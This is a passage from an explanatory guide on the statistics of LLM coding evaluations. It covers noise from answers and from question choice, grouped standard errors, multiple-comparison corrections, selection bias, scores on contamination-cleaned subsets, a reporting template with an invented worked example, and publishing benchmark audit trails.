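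Averaging over more runs reduces the noise from a model's varying answers but not the noise from the choice of questions, a distinction Wang (2025) draws in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Running the same 100 pairs a thousand times would show precisely how well the model does on them, but another 100 pairs from the same source could still give a different result. Wang finds that when two models answer the same questions, the noise from varying answers is usually the larger of the two. On HumanEval, two models must typically differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing their results by question or averaging over runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

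These savings may be smaller for paired tasks. Wang's figures come from different models answering identical questions. With paired tasks, the altered rule may affect some tasks far more than others, and further runs would not reduce that variation.

### Related tasks

The formulas also assume that the 100 pairs are independent, which they often aren't. If they come from 20 projects with five pairs each, a model that knows one project well may do well on all five of its familiar forms. Miller handles this by grouping the tasks. With d for the difference on each pair and d̄ for the average difference,

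standard error = √(Σ (sum of d − d̄ within one project)²) / n

where Σ adds up the squares for all the projects. If the five pairs from each project always gave the same difference, the evaluator would in effect have 20 observations instead of 100. The standard error would rise from 5.7 to 12.8 points, and the interval would widen from 24–46 to about 10–60. Real tasks usually fall somewhere in between. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that grouping roughly tripled the standard error.

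Grouped intervals of this kind are unreliable when there are few groups. In small simulated tests by Bowyer and colleagues, they were still too narrow, and only a Bayesian model of the groups produced intervals that contained the true value close to the stated 95% of the time. Taking one or two tasks from each of many projects avoids much of the problem.

A report with many comparisons also needs to correct for the number of tests. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. At least one difference falsely looked significant in 19% of the simulations. On real results for six models, five of the 15 differences looked significant before the correction and three did afterward.

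### Tasks chosen because a model failed them

The example would be worthless if the evaluator had chosen the 100 pairs by looking at the tested model's results. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 400 tasks in either form. The evaluator runs both forms once and keeps the roughly 100 pairs where the model solved the familiar form and failed the unfamiliar one, because these look like clear cases of recall. On those pairs, the model's success rate is 100% for the familiar form and 0% for the unfamiliar one. If the evaluator runs the model on the same pairs again, both rates will be about 50%.

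New runs remove this part of the bias, but the chosen tasks may still be unusually hard for the model used to select them. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered language tests by removing questions that were easy for a given model. No model moved up the ranking on a test filtered with its own pretrained version. Some recent benchmarks also drop questions that too many models in a panel answer correctly, according to *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026). If the tested model is on the panel and the comparison group isn't, the filter alone can produce a difference between them.

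Selecting by success causes the opposite error, a score that is too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) repeatedly split SWE-bench Verified into random halves, picked the model with the highest score on one half, and checked it on the other. The winner's score on the first half was about two points too high on average. An evaluator who tries ten prompts and reports only the best score makes the same mistake.

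The evaluator should choose tasks by familiarity, available code and difficulty before the tested model attempts them. If the test needs tasks that are hard for models, the evaluator can use models outside both groups to filter them.

### A second score on the cleaned subset

If a probe shows that the model can reproduce details of the published solution for 30 of the 100 familiar tasks, the evaluator should still report the score for all 100 pairs and add a second score for the other 70.

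| | Familiar form | Unfamiliar form | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 pairs | 90% | 55% | 35 points |
| 30 flagged pairs | 97% | 47% | 50 points |
| 70 other pairs | 87% | 59% | 29 points |

The larger drop on the flagged pairs is consistent with recall. But the 29-point drop on the other 70 pairs doesn't measure the effect of the altered rule alone, because the probe will have missed some stored solutions. The comparison group's 20-point drop covers all 100 pairs, so it also needs to be recalculated on the same 70.

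The result depends on the rule for flagging tasks, so the report has to state that rule. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) notes that OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for matching runs of 8 to 13 tokens in 2020, but for any of three random 50-character strings in 2023.

### A reporting template

The report should list each result next to the claim it supports. For the invented example, that could look like this:

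| Item | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Known idea, many implementations | 90 of 100 (83–94%) | Success on published tasks of this kind, including any recall |
| Known idea, no implementations found | 55 of 100 (45–64%) | Success on altered tasks of this kind |
| Unfamiliar idea, with or without published code | Not tested | Nothing |
| Paired drop | 35 points (24 to 46) | The altered form is harder for this model |
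| Excess over comparison group | 15 points (−1 to 31), log-odds 1.0 (0.1 to 2.0) | Exposure may have helped, but chance could explain the excess |
| Help on the unfamiliar form | 62% with explanation, 80% with helper code added | How far this help, in this order, raises the score |
| Tool access | Python interpreter, no internet, one submission | The scores apply to this setting |
| Checks for stored answers | One probe flagged 30 familiar tasks | The model holds details of at least some published solutions |
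| Cleaned subset | 61 of 70 familiar, 41 of 70 unfamiliar | The drop doesn't depend only on the flagged tasks |

The report should also give the number of runs and projects, the model's version and training cutoff, and the probe's error rates if the evaluator has measured them.

The 55% is closer to the model's success rate at construction than the 90% is, but it isn't a clean measure of c in the earlier mixture formula, because a model can retrieve most of a known solution and work out only the altered step. A fair summary of the example would be:

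> The model solved 90% of the published tasks and 55% of the altered versions. A second model, which could not have learned the published solutions, fell from 80% to 60% on the same tasks. The first model's larger drop suggests that exposure raised its score on the published tasks, but 100 pairs of tasks are too few to be sure.

### Publishing the audit trail

Readers can check such a claim only if the evaluator publishes the evidence for it. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would show how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would include both scores.

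Ganhotra's main case is OpenAI's reversal on SWE-bench Verified and then on SWE-Bench Pro. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its estimate of the share of broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro but not the label for each task, so nobody else can recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks.

Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported scores of 73.1% for the new model and 68.5% for GPT-5.4 on an internal coding test, but did not describe the tasks. If each model attempted each task once, the 4.6-point gap could easily be due to chance on a test of 100 tasks, but would be fairly solid evidence of an improvement on a test of 2,000.

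Published tasks and solutions can end up in the training data of later models, and so can audits of those tasks. OpenAI named the function `get_annotation` when it described the flaw in the pylint task, and a model trained on that description could supply the name without having seen the original project. Ganhotra's request to disclose the tests' unstated requirements therefore makes most sense for benchmarks that are already public. In a private benchmark, the evaluator should correct the task description instead.

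Much of the record, though, reveals nothing about the tasks. Anyone can recalculate the paired interval from the four counts in the first table. A file with each pair's anonymous number, its project code and the result of every run would let outsiders redo the grouping, the cleaned subset and the comparison between models. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) released results in this detail for 19 models, along with its test items, so readers can recompute every figure without running a model.

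Readers can't tell from anonymous results whether the hidden tests were fair or whether the altered rule was rare in published code. To help them judge, the evaluator could let an outside reviewer read the private tasks under a non-disclosure agreement, and publish a few example pairs that no longer count towards the score. The evaluator can publish the full set when it retires the test, but it will need new pairs to test any model trained after that date.
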